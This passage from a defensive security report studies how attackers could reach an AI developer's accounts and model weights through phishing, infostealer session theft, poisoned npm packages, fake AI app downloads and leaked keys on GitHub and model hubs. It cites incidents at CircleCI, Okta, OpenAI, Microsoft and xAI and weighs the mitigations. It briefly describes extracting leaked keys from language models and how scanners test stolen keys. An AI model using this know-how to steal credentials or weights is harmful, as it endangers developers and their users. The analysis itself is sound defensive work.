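Cloudflare's staff sent the first reports within about a minute, and two minutes later the security team had confirmed that company devices could not open the fake page. Attackers relaying an app code would have needed less than a minute to log in, but the hosting provider took 36 minutes from the first reports to shut the site, and Cloudflare finished resetting the stolen passwords 11 minutes after that.

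The comparison with Twilio is suggestive, but the two companies differed in more than their second factor. Cloudflare does not say which second factor Twilio used, and the attackers may have worked harder on one company than the other. Cloudflare also sells some of the security products it credits in its account. The events inside Cloudflare are stronger evidence, because the attackers tried to log in with three valid passwords and could not get past the security key.

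Three out of 76 is about 4%, close to the share of simulated emails that led to a dangerous action in the trial by Lain and colleagues. At that rate, the chance that all 76 people would resist a single round of messages is less than 5%. A sizable company should expect to lose some passwords, however good its training.

The keys worked partly because Cloudflare did not allow weaker second factors. In a later post, Cloudflare (2022) wrote that it had used only phishing-resistant second factors since February 2021. If employees had been able to use a code instead, the fake page could have asked them for one.

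### Whom the trials studied, and what they left out

The people in these samples were hospital staff, employees of a logistics and finance company, university staff and volunteers, and ordinary users of Google and Microsoft accounts. None of the samples came from an AI developer. AI researchers probably know more about computers than most of these people, which might help. But Lain and colleagues found no significant difference between employees who used computers often and those who rarely did, and the highest click rates came from volunteers recruited around universities. Researchers are also used to emails from strangers proposing a collaboration, the lure that the human experts chose for those volunteers.

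Simulated phishing emails can overstate or understate how vulnerable staff are. UC San Diego Health set its mail filters to let the test messages through, but filters would stop some real ones. Employers also cannot test staff with everything a criminal would try. The company in the trial by Lain and colleagues cancelled an exercise that imitated CEO fraud because it caused too much confusion. Most of the trials recorded only clicks, but clicking a link does not give away a password, and a password alone does not open an account that requires a hardware key.

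For a company that has already bought security keys, the weakness that matters most may be fallback sign-in methods, which are also the least studied. Google's system chose the strongest challenge an account could support, and an attacker who failed it could not ask for an easier one. But if the owner had not registered a phone, Google might fall back on a question such as where she had last signed in, and protection against phishing could drop to 10% (Google, 2019). Companies keep fallbacks because users cannot always complete the stronger challenge. In one Google experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when asked for it.

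No trial described here tested a company that issues hardware keys but still accepts codes from people who have forgotten their keys or from contractors who never received one. An attacker who can choose which factor to attack will choose the code, so the figures for text messages and authenticator apps are a better guide to the security of those accounts than the perfect score for keys.

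## Infostealer malware and stolen browser sessions

A hardware key protects an account only during login. Afterwards the browser keeps a session token, which malware on the employee's computer can copy. Criminals mostly do this with infostealers, malware that searches a computer for saved credentials and sends them to the attacker.

### What an infostealer copies

Infostealer malware's main targets include the passwords saved in browsers and the cookies that contain session tokens. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, a post for Google, explain that the malware can take the cookies already on the computer or wait and take new ones as the user logs in to more accounts. Because sophisticated malware can read the same files and memory as the browser, they conclude that software alone cannot reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating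 system.

A programmer's computer holds credentials beyond those saved in the browser. One infostealer that spread in May 2026 looked for GitHub tokens, cloud API keys, credentials for publishing software and the secrets used by automated build systems, according to Mint's *OpenAI says no user data stolen after supply-chain hackers accessed employee devices*. It also took SSH keys, which programmers use to log in to remote machines. Coding tools store their own tokens too. An AI researcher who writes and runs code probably has most of these credentials on her laptop.

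One stolen browser session can give a thief access to connected cloud applications without a new request for a second factor, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026), which summarises a report by the security company Acronis. Under the NIST limits described earlier, that access could continue for up to 30 days.

### How criminals sell the haul

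Stolen credentials are often used by someone other than the person who infected the computer. Ackerman and colleagues write that thieves bundle, trade and sell the access they collect. The data from one infected computer is usually called a log, and a buyer can search many logs for the login pages of a particular company. Acronis warns that ransomware gangs and espionage groups can get into a company this way.

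This makes RAND's classes of attacker harder to apply. An amateur who spreads malware through pirated games might collect an AI developer's login without recognising it, then sell it to a group with far more skill and money. The buyer would start with a valid login, and the company might never connect the two attackers.

### CircleCI, 2022–2023

CircleCI runs automated builds for other software companies, so it stores many of their keys. Its incident report is an unusually detailed account of what an attacker did with one stolen session.

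Malware infected a CircleCI engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022, and the company's antivirus software did not detect it. The malware copied a single sign-on session that the engineer had opened with two-factor authentication. The attacker used the session from another location to impersonate the engineer. The engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems, so the attacker could get into some of those systems.

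The attacker appears to have explored CircleCI's systems on 19 December and copied customers' keys and tokens on 22 December. CircleCI had encrypted the stored data, but the attacker took the encryption keys from a running program. Encryption at rest has this weakness wherever a program uses the data, because something on the machine must be able to decrypt it.

CircleCI learned of the problem when a customer reported suspicious activity on 29 December. By 4 January the company had worked out how the attacker got in, and it shut down the engineer's access that afternoon, 19 days after the infection. Two hours later it cut off production access for nearly all employees. It finished replacing its customers' GitHub tokens on 7 January.

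When CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had told it of unauthorised access to their other systems. The true number could be higher, since CircleCI could not see whether anyone had used the stolen keys elsewhere. The account is the company's own, but it includes embarrassing details, and CircleCI hired outside specialists to check its findings.

### Snowflake's customers, 2024

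In spring 2024, criminals logged in to many companies' Snowflake accounts, copied the data stored there and used it for extortion. Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google, investigated with Snowflake and called the group UNC5537. The campaign had begun by 14 April, according to TechTarget.

The attackers mostly used passwords that infostealers had taken from computers outside Snowflake. TechRepublic's *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* reports that some dated from November 2020 and still worked more than three years later. Mandiant and Snowflake found that credentials for at least 79.7% of the accounts the attackers used had previously been exposed.

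SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* identifies three weaknesses: the accounts had no multi-factor authentication, their owners had not changed the stolen passwords, and no lists restricted logins to approved networks. Fixing any one of them could have stopped many of the logins. The engineer at CircleCI had used a second factor, but the attacker still got in because the malware stole the session instead of the password.

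Mandiant found that some infostealers had infected contractors' computers that were also used for gaming and pirated software. It warned that contractors often use one unmonitored device to reach several organisations (quoted in The Stack's *Mandiant confirms 165 Snowflake breach victims*). An AI developer could therefore have a login stolen from a computer it has never managed, such as one used by a contractor who evaluates its models.

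Press reports made the number of victims sound more certain than it was. In a statement quoted by Duo's *Mandiant*, Mandiant wrote that it and Snowflake had notified about 165 "potentially exposed" organisations. SecurityWeek called these organisations "affected", and The Stack's headline called them breach victims.

Snowflake stood to benefit from the finding that the passwords were stolen from its customers, since the alternative was a flaw in its service. Records of earlier password exposure support the finding for about four-fifths of the accounts. The remaining passwords may have appeared in logs that the investigators never obtained, or the attackers may have got them some other way.

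### Okta's support files, 2023

Okta is an identity provider that other companies rely on for single sign-on. From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an attacker had access to its customer support system through a service account. According to *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), the account's password probably leaked through an employee's personal Google profile. The employee had signed in to the profile in the browser on an Okta laptop, and the browser had saved the service account's username and password to it.

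Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, says someone most likely compromised the employee's personal Google account or personal device. An infostealer would be consistent with this, but Okta has not shown that one was involved.

Okta's support system held recordings of browser traffic that customers had uploaded for troubleshooting, some of which contained live session tokens. The attacker obtained files belonging to 134 customers and used the tokens to take over sessions at five of them. One of the five was Cloudflare, whose hardware keys had stopped a phishing attack the year before. The keys did not prevent this takeover because the stolen token came from a login that had already succeeded.

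Customers noticed the attack before Okta did. The password-manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, but Okta suspected that 1Password had suffered a malware or phishing attack. For 14 days Okta's investigators missed the downloads because they were looking at the wrong type of log entry. They found the service account on 16 October using a network address from another customer, BeyondTrust.

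Okta first said that the breach affected fewer than 1% of its customers. In late November it announced that the attacker had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its customer support users, according to Krebs on Security (2023). Those addresses would be useful for phishing, because many people who contact an identity provider's support staff administer logins for their own companies.

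### Poisoned software packages

Programmers usually rely on packages that other people publish through registries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. If an attacker publishes a malicious version of a popular package, it can run on the computers of everyone who installs it. Attackers used npm packages to steal developers' tokens in August and September 2025, and a larger campaign in 2026 reached at least two AI developers.

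In May 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of free tools for building websites. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack*, the campaign's name, Mini Shai-Hulud, refers to an earlier worm, Shai-Hulud, which also spread by itself. Stolen credentials let these worms spread, because a token that can publish a developer's packages can also publish infected versions of them.

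TanStack said none of its maintainers had lost a password or token to phishing. The attackers had instead stolen a publishing token from its automated build system as the system created it. Short-lived tokens do not help against an attacker who controls the system that requests them.

The malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices, accessed some of the internal source-code repositories they could open, and sent out what OpenAI called "limited credential material", according to The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026). OpenAI isolated the devices, ended the employees' sessions and replaced every credential in the affected repositories. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), OpenAI reports finding no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or compromised its production systems or intellectual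 property.

The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. A thief could have used one to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as genuine, so OpenAI replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. It had already replaced its Mac certificates in April, after an automated build job downloaded a malicious version of another package, Axios. The Hacker News attributes that attack to a North Korean group.

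The attackers do not appear to have singled out the two OpenAI employees. They attacked everyone who installed the packages, and still reached internal code repositories at one of the leading AI developers. This is stronger evidence of exposure than a failed phishing campaign. But it is weak evidence about whether attackers could reach model weights this way, because the malware was built to collect credentials quickly, not to explore a research cluster. The description of the damage also comes from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check it.

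The French AI developer Mistral AI also found an infected developer device. The attackers published malicious versions of Mistral's own packages, which stayed online for about three hours, according to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages*. The npm versions did not work because they referred to a missing file, but a Python version ran a malicious script.

Mistral and the attackers disagree about what else was stolen. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that TeamPCP offered five gigabytes of Mistral's internal code for $25,000 and claimed that it included code for training models. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system, but said the data was not from its core repositories and that its research environments were safe. Both accounts may be biased, because TeamPCP was trying to sell the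 code and Mistral had reason to play down the loss. The low price might mean that the code was not very valuable, or that TeamPCP had trouble finding a buyer.

In a related attack, TeamPCP got a malicious extension for a popular code editor onto a GitHub employee's computer. The extension collected access tokens, which the attackers used to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, according to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached*. Many tools that programmers install can read the same files as the programmer, so a malicious extension does not need to get past the browser's defenses or the login page.

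TeamPCP also made its worm freely available and offered a $1,000 prize for compromising open-source packages with it. The campaign was still active in late August, when Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more malicious versions of a package. All ten had valid provenance, a signed record of how and where a package was built. Provenance can expose a package built outside the genuine build system, but not one built on that system while an attacker controls it. Socket sells tools for detecting malicious packages.

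### Fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads

Criminals also persuade people to install infostealers by imitating AI products. *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* (Sultan, 2026) reports that they use fake downloads and setup guides for ChatGPT and Claude to steal corporate credentials and browser session data. Some pages tell visitors to copy and run a command, supposedly to install the program or fix an error.

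Between 15 April and 5 October 2026, the security company ANY.RUN studied campaigns that used fake versions of ChatGPT and Claude to steal passwords. At least 45% of the cases involved a command for the victim to copy and run, according to Playtech's *Hackerii folosesc versiuni false de ChatGPT și Claude pentru a fura parole*. Programmers are a good target for this trick because installing the genuine versions of tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, often involves running a command too.

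Checking the web address does not always help, because attackers have put false instructions in shared conversations on the real ChatGPT and Claude websites, then bought advertisements that led to them. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) stresses that such campaigns use the names of AI services without compromising the services.

Three security companies have published figures for attacks that imitate AI brands.

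| Company | What it counted | Brand imitated most often |
|---|---|---|
| ANY.RUN | 1,258 public analyses of suspicious activity | Claude, about 48% |
| Kaspersky | More than 92,000 detected attacks, January to May 2026 | ChatGPT, 49% |
| Sophos | 38 incidents | Claude, 26 of the 38 |

These figures don't measure the number of victims. ANY.RUN runs a sandbox, an isolated system where people can open a suspicious file or link to see what it does. Several people may submit the same file, and most victims submit nothing. The total also depends on how many people use ANY.RUN. Kaspersky counted attacks that its software detected, according to Dawn's *Fake AI apps become top malware lure, says report*, so its figure excludes computers without that software.

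The companies disagree about the most common lure, probably because their data cover different people. Help Net Security's *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware* reports that many of the Sophos incidents involved fake installation guides, which suit programmers. Kaspersky's figures may include more home users, who are more likely to look for ChatGPT. If so, the ANY.RUN and Sophos figures better indicate which lures an AI developer's staff would encounter, though 38 incidents is a small sample.

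These companies also sell protection against the attacks they count. *Fake AI Attacks Spread Across US Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026), an article about ANY.RUN's figures, addresses firms that manage security for other businesses, which are potential ANY.RUN customers. The figures may still be accurate, but companies that sell protection have little reason to explain how few of the attacks succeeded.

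Acronis, which sells security software, found more than 575 malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run tasks on a user's computer. It also found malware on Hugging Face disguised as models and datasets. AI researchers routinely download such files for work, so general advice to avoid unfamiliar downloads would be hard for them to follow.

### Counts of "stolen ChatGPT accounts"

Security companies sometimes announce that they have found large numbers of stolen ChatGPT accounts. They usually get these numbers by collecting infostealer logs from criminal markets and counting the entries for ChatGPT's login page. Each entry comes from an infected computer on which someone had saved a ChatGPT password or had an open session, so the entries are not evidence that anyone broke into OpenAI.

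Infostealer logs will contain many accounts from a popular service even if the service's own security is perfect. If a service has 500 million users and infostealers infect the computers of one user in 1,000, the logs will contain 500,000 of its accounts. A count of stolen accounts may also include duplicates, passwords that no longer work, and entries from old logs that criminals have repackaged and sold as new.

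Nearly all of these accounts belong to customers. Someone who takes over a customer's account can read that person's conversations and use the model at their expense, but does not get an employee's access to source code or the research cluster. To find stolen staff logins, an investigator would have to search the infostealer logs for credentials to the developer's identity provider and internal systems. Security companies sell searches of this kind, so publishing a large count of stolen accounts also helps them advertise.

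The two kinds of account can overlap. The security firm Hacktron got into some of OpenAI's systems in July 2026 through employees' ChatGPT accounts. Customers and staff may also paste passwords into chats. A few accounts in the logs could therefore matter a great deal, but the total doesn't show how many do.

### Managed devices and shorter sessions

A company can require staff to work on managed devices, which it configures and monitors. It can then restrict what people install and refuse logins from other computers. Either measure would have helped against the Snowflake attackers, who used passwords taken from unmonitored computers. After its own breach, Okta stopped employees from signing in to the browser on work laptops with personal Google profiles.

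Malware can still infect managed devices. CircleCI's antivirus software missed the infection on its engineer's laptop, and the two devices infected at OpenAI were part of its corporate environment. Restricting software is harder at a company whose researchers install new packages every day. The company could allow only package versions that are at least several days old. This rule would have excluded the malicious Mistral packages, which were online for about three hours, but it would also delay urgent security fixes.

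Shorter sessions make a stolen token less valuable. If malware copies a token at a random moment during a session of length *L*, the chance that the token still works after a delay *d* is 1 − *d*/*L*, as long as *d* is shorter than *L*. With 30-day sessions, a token that a criminal buys three days after the theft has a 90% chance of still working. With 24-hour sessions, it will have expired.

Shorter session lifetimes help against criminals who sell logs but much less against an attacker who uses the token immediately. Malware that stays on the computer can also copy a new token after each login. CircleCI's attacker might therefore have succeeded even if the engineer had logged in every morning.

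CircleCI responded by asking for further proof of identity before an employee could enter production systems, even during a valid session, which stops a thief who has only a copied token. An AI developer could protect weight storage the same way by requiring a touch of a hardware key for each access, though researchers would probably object if they had to do it often.

### Sessions bound to one device

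The main scheme for the device-bound sessions mentioned earlier is Google's Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), which works in the Chrome browser.

1. When the user logs in, Chrome creates a pair of keys in a security chip on the computer. The private key cannot leave the chip.
2. Chrome sends the public key to the website, which stores it with the session.
3. The website issues a cookie that lasts only a short time.
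4. When the cookie is about to expire, the website asks Chrome to prove that it still has the private key. If it does, the website issues a new cookie.

Someone who copies the cookie to another computer can use it until it expires but cannot renew it. Each session has its own key pair, so websites cannot use the keys to track a person across sites.

Google announced Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in April 2024 and released it for Chrome on Windows in spring 2026, with a Mac version to follow. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) states that DBSC has been on by default for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows since 28 May 2026 and that administrators cannot turn it off. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions, but they give no figure and work for Google, which developed DBSC.

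Other websites have to add support for key-bound sessions themselves. Okta took part in trials, but a company's staff also use chat, documents and code repositories, each with its own session token. Ackerman and colleagues are still working on single sign-on, so that a session at another service stays tied to the key used at the identity provider. Until then, a thief might be unable to use an employee's stolen identity-provider session but still able to use her chat session.

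Starting with Windows also leaves out computers like the infected CircleCI laptop, which was almost certainly a Mac because the malicious files that CircleCI listed include a Mac disk image. Computers without a security chip are not covered either. Google is considering keys stored in software for them, but malware could copy those more easily.

After the 2023 breach, Okta released a different kind of session binding that customers could turn on for their Okta administrators. It makes administrators log in again when their network changes. It doesn't need a special chip, but it inconveniences people who travel, and it could fail against an attacker who sends traffic through the victim's computer.

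Binding does not stop malware from using the session on the infected computer, where the private key is available. It also does not stop relay phishing, because the login takes place on the attacker's machine and the session would be bound to it. Hardware keys block relay phishing, so a company needs both hardware keys and binding.

Session binding also doesn't cover credentials outside the browser, such as SSH keys, cloud keys and the tokens that coding tools store. The malware that reached OpenAI and Mistral in May 2026 searched for these.

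## Scans for leaked keys in code repositories and model hubs

Programmers publish many access keys by accident, so an attacker can sometimes find one without infecting anyone's computer. RAND's experts gave even amateurs a 40–60% chance of getting closer to a company's weights through exposed credentials. Security companies and academic researchers have tried to count leaked keys by scanning GitHub and model hubs, sites like Hugging Face where developers share models, datasets and small apps.

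### How keys become public

A programmer may paste a key into the code to get a script working. If she uploads the code to a public repository, anyone can read the key. Deleting the file later does not remove the key, because the repository keeps earlier versions of every file. Other people's copies of the repository, called forks, keep the key too.

Keys also end up in settings files and in notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. Wiz's *Exposure Report*, a cloud-security firm's survey of AI companies, describes finding keys for LangChain, which makes tools for building AI apps, in both kinds of file. Newer AI tools have added more places for keys to leak. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the annual report of a company that sells leak detection, counts 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol,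 a standard for connecting AI models to other services. Setup guides for some popular tools show keys typed into these files.

Code written with AI exposed secrets more often than other code for much of 2025. A secret appeared in 3.2% of the public commits (uploads of changed code) that Anthropic's Claude Code had helped write, compared with 1.5% of all commits. The difference had disappeared by December. From April onward, Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as other commits, which may explain part of the gap.

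Staff sometimes publish company keys from personal accounts, which their employer's scanners may not cover. Contractors do the same with their clients' keys. GitGuardian linked 1,834 critical or highly sensitive leaks to developers at 13 consulting firms.

Published data can also contain keys. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found working API keys in a research collection of chats with AI models, where users had pasted them into their questions. In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026), researchers got three commercial or openly available models to output keys that also appeared in public GitHub code. Removing a key from GitHub therefore does not remove it from models already trained on it.

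### How a scanner finds and tests a key

Many services give their keys a recognisable format, such as a fixed prefix, that scanners can search for. These keys made up 55.4% of the secrets that GitGuardian found in 2025. The rest were generic secrets, such as passwords and private keys, which have no standard format.

A scanner can look for generic secrets by measuring how random a string looks, usually by its entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of the string taken up by character *i*. A placeholder made of a single repeated letter has an entropy of 0, while a string of 32 different characters has an entropy of 5 bits per character. Entropy checks can miss real passwords made of ordinary words and flag harmless file identifiers, so many scanners also use a trained classifier that looks at the surrounding code.

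*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier based on a large language model scored 0.985 out of 1 on its test data, using a measure that combines missed secrets and false alarms. When real secrets are rare, many of the strings that even an accurate classifier flags can be harmless. For example, if one string in 100 is a secret, a classifier that finds 98.5% of secrets and wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless strings will be correct in only about 40% of its flags.

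The simplest way to test a key is to send it to the service that issued it. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes how the security company Lasso did this with Hugging Face tokens. The response showed whether a token worked, who owned it, which organisations the owner belonged to and what permissions the token had.

A failed test is harder to interpret. A key may fail because the company accepts it only from its own network, where an intruder could still use it. Many internal passwords have no public service to test them against. GitGuardian counted 1.3 million secrets that it could not test among its customers' open cases, and rated 17,000 of them critical using its risk score. It estimates that a company dealing only with confirmed keys would miss 46% of its critical secrets. About 10% of the working keys, however, had little value to an attacker, for example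 because they opened only a test environment.

Testing a leaked key means using someone else's credential without permission. For ethical reasons, *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* did not test the keys it found. It checked only that they appeared in public code, which suggests they were real but not that they still worked. Lasso, by contrast, used one token to create a test page in Meta's Hugging Face account.

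### Leaked keys on GitHub

The largest count, by GitGuardian, covers all of public GitHub. It found 28,649,024 new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Public commits grew by 42.7%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Leaked keys for AI services rose by 81% to 1,275,105, about 4% of the total.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes GitGuardian's counts as a vendor measurement rather than a census, because they depend on which formats the software recognises and how it treats duplicates. Filtering out false alarms also changes the counts. GitGuardian first reported almost 23.8 million secrets for 2024, but after rerunning its old data through a new filter, it now gives about 21 million.

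In November 2025, Wiz published a scan of the private companies on Forbes's list of 50 leading AI businesses, which includes Anthropic but leaves out public companies such as Google and Microsoft. Wiz found that 65% had leaked at least one secret that it could verify. It excluded the few companies with no presence on GitHub and did not publish how many remained, but 65% would be roughly 30 companies.

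Wiz searched places that ordinary scans miss, including old versions of files, deleted forks, automated build logs and short code snippets. It also searched the personal repositories of staff. It identified staff from each company's public list of members on GitHub, then looked for more among the company's GitHub followers, contributors to its code and related accounts on other sites. One company with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub.

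GitGuardian found at least one secret in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored in 2025. At that rate, a company with 20 repositories would have about a 68% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.944²⁰), assuming leaks are independent across repositories. This is close to Wiz's 65%, so Wiz's result does not mean that AI companies are unusually careless. The comparison is rough, because Wiz counted only verified secrets but looked in many more places.

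The figure also counts a company that leaked one minor key the same as one that leaked access to all its models. Wiz named only two of the companies with leaks, LangChain and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, and did not say whether Anthropic was among the others. Its most serious example was a Hugging Face token, in a deleted fork, that gave access to about 1,000 private models at an unnamed company on the list. Employees there had also leaked keys to Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs, and these keys exposed the training data for many private models.

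### Leaked keys on model hubs

Lasso's November 2023 scan of GitHub and Hugging Face, now mainly of historical interest, found 1,681 working Hugging Face tokens. They gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of these tokens, 655 allowed changes as well as reading, and 77 of those allowed changes to an organisation's files. Lanyado reports that the researchers could have altered Meta's Llama 2 and reached more than 10,000 private models.

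Hugging Face has since added a scanner that looks for secrets. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) collected 972,546 public apps from Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope between September 2024 and December 2025. They searched the apps' code and container images, which package an app with all its software, and found 3,418 different hard-coded tokens in 4,846 apps, about 0.5% of the total. Most were in the source code of apps on Hugging Face, which suggests that its scanner misses many keys, although it may have flagged some whose owners did nothing.

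Copying spreads these leaks. An official Replicate app contained a Hugging Face token belonging to Replicate's team, and the same token appeared in the container images of 76 other apps, probably because developers had built theirs on the original.

The platforms advise developers to store secrets separately from the code, but Gu and colleagues found that secrets stored this way can still leak. Their software flagged 936 Hugging Face apps that might be printing stored secrets in logs that anyone could read. The researchers checked 500 of these by hand and confirmed 94 leaks, so the true total is probably closer to 180. In 2024, Hugging Face also disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to the secrets it stored for users' apps.

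The two hub scans do not show whether the problem is getting better or worse. Lasso looked for one kind of token in all public code and confirmed that each one worked. Gu and colleagues looked for many kinds of token, but only in apps, and counted all the tokens they detected, some of which may have expired.

### Microsoft's storage token, 2020–2023

In June 2023, Wiz was scanning the internet for exposed cloud storage when it found a Microsoft repository that offered free image-recognition models. The download link also gave access to 38 terabytes of private files, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. The files included backups of two employees' work computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages from 359 people.

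The link contained a shared access signature, a kind of storage token used on Microsoft's Azure cloud. To make one, an employee chooses which files it covers, what its holder may do and when it expires. The employee's browser then signs these terms with the storage account's master key. Anyone with the link can send the terms and signature to Azure, which checks the signature and allows whatever the terms permit.

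Azure does not record the creation of account shared access signature (SAS) tokens, so administrators cannot look up which ones exist. To revoke one, they have to replace the storage account key that signed it, which also disables every other token signed with that key.

The token gave full control of the whole storage account, including the power to delete and overwrite files, although the employee could have limited it to reading the model files. An attacker could have replaced the models with altered versions. The models were in a file format that can run code when loaded, so anyone who loaded a model from Microsoft's download page could have run the attacker's code.

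The token first appeared on GitHub in July 2020 and was set to expire on 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, someone at Microsoft extended it to 2051, presumably because the download link had stopped working. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled the token two days later, after almost three years of exposure. Without the extension, it would have been exposed for less than 15 months.

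Microsoft (2023) acknowledges that its scanner had already detected the link, but its process had wrongly marked it as a false alarm. It says the incident exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. However, Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services in the backups, which might have let an attacker go further. Both accounts could be right if the passwords no longer worked. The two employees had left by the time Microsoft published its account, but Microsoft does not say that their passwords had stopped working.

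It is also unclear whether anyone else used the token. Azure logs the use of such tokens only if the customer turns on logging for the storage account, and neither company says whether Microsoft had done so. The models in the repository were meant to be public, and neither company mentions secret model weights among the exposed files.

### xAI's model keys, 2025

In 2025, two people published keys to models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that one of them, a member of xAI's technical staff, published a key that worked on at least 60 fine-tuned and private models, including an unreleased version and a development version of xAI's chatbot, Grok. The names of other models suggested that xAI had adapted them for work at Musk's other companies, and GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier thought that some had been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla.

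GitGuardian's automatic system alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to report the problem through xAI's bug-bounty programme. A few hours later, the repository disappeared from GitHub.

The second leak came on 13 July, when an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) published a script containing an xAI key. The key gave access to at least 52 models, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). The employee's repository came down shortly after a security consultant emailed him, but the key still worked when the article appeared the next day.

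Someone holding either key could have sent requests to xAI's models and read the answers. That would have given a competitor an early look at an unreleased model, and answers from a specialised model might have revealed some of its training data. Even a list of model names is useful, because it shows what a company is working on. GitGuardian's marketing chief also suggested that an attacker could alter a model, but neither article reports that the keys allowed changes to xAI's models or access to their files.

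xAI could end this access by cancelling the keys, whereas anyone who had copied files from Microsoft's storage account would have kept them.

### What each kind of key opens

The keys in the two cases had very different uses, but a scan would count each as one secret. The table lists the access that each kind of key typically gives, though the actual access depends on the permissions its owner chose.

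| Kind of key | What its holder can do | Can it reach stored weights? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-query key | Send requests to the models its owner can use | No | xAI, 2025 |
| Training-record key | Read records of training runs, sometimes including data | Usually not | Unnamed AI company (Wiz) |
| Model-hub token, read only | Download private models and datasets | Yes, if the developer keeps them on the hub | 1,000 private models (Wiz) |
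| Model-hub token, write access | Replace or add models and datasets | Yes, and it can alter them | Llama 2, 2023 (Lanyado) |
| Storage token | Read the files it covers and, with full control, replace or delete them | Yes, if it covers them | Microsoft, 2020–2023 |
| Code-repository token | Read code, and sometimes change it | Not directly | GitHub's internal repositories, 2026 |
| Cluster credential | Whatever the account's role permits | Yes, if the role allows it | Full control of a financial company's cluster (GitGuardian) |

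A storage token found on GitHub might not give an outsider access to a developer's model weights if the weight storage accepts only private network connections, as OpenAI's may. It could still help an intruder who had already got into the network through a stolen login.

Such an intruder would also find keys that public scans cannot detect. GitGuardian found secrets in 32.2% of internal repositories, nearly six times the rate for public ones. In 28% of the internal cases it recorded in 2025, the secret was entirely outside code, in chat, task-tracking and document tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. These figures appear to come from GitGuardian's customers, who may differ from other companies, but they suggest that access to an employee's chat account could quickly lead to credentials that give more access.

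### How long leaked keys keep working

GitGuardian reports that, of the keys it confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. If the remaining keys stopped working at the same rate, half of them would still work nearly eight years later.

This sample probably makes owners look slower to cancel leaked keys than they are, because it leaves out keys that owners cancelled before GitGuardian first tested them and probably includes many from forgotten test accounts. Even so, it suggests that an owner who doesn't cancel a leaked key quickly may never do so.

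Notifying owners has had mixed results. Microsoft disabled its token within two days, and Lanyado says that many organisations, including Meta and Google, cancelled theirs on the day Lasso contacted them. But almost half of the notices Wiz sent to AI companies got no reply or never reached the right person. When GitGuardian and Google alerted 600 organisations about leaked private keys for websites, fewer than 10% responded.

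The response to a leaked key may depend partly on who is alerted. xAI's employee received an automatic email in March, which he may have missed or ignored. After the security team became involved, the repository was removed within hours. An alert sent only to the person who made the mistake can leave the company unaware of the leak.

Programmers may also think it safer to leave a leaked key active, because cancelling it could break a service if they don't update every copy in use. In data from 6,943 computers infected by a software-package worm, GitGuardian found that each working key appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

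### Blocking, cancelling and limiting keys

GitHub's push protection checks uploads for common types of key and can block them before they become public. GitGuardian thinks this is partly why the number of secrets per repository has stayed stable. But push protection has to recognise a key's format, and new services appear faster than scanners can add them. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, in 2025, and cites them as an example of this delay. AI companies can help by giving their keys a distinctive format and asking the makers of scanners to support it.

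Automatic cancellation works even if the owner never reads the warning. Lanyado notes that GitHub cancels its own tokens when they appear in public repositories, which it can do because it both issued the tokens and finds them. To cancel another company's key, GitHub would need that company to cooperate. Few owners of the leaked website keys replied, but the authorities that had issued the matching certificates eventually cancelled them all. Automatic cancellation may shut down a working service without warning, but this is probably acceptable for a key that anyone can read.

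Blocking and cancellation don't help when the scanner fails to recognise a key, but narrow permissions still limit the loss. If Microsoft's token had allowed only reading the model files, publishing it would have given people nothing that the repository didn't already offer. If the xAI employee had used a key limited to public models, the leak would not have exposed unreleased ones. Developers often have to choose these limits in advance, when a broad key is quicker to create and less likely to cause errors.

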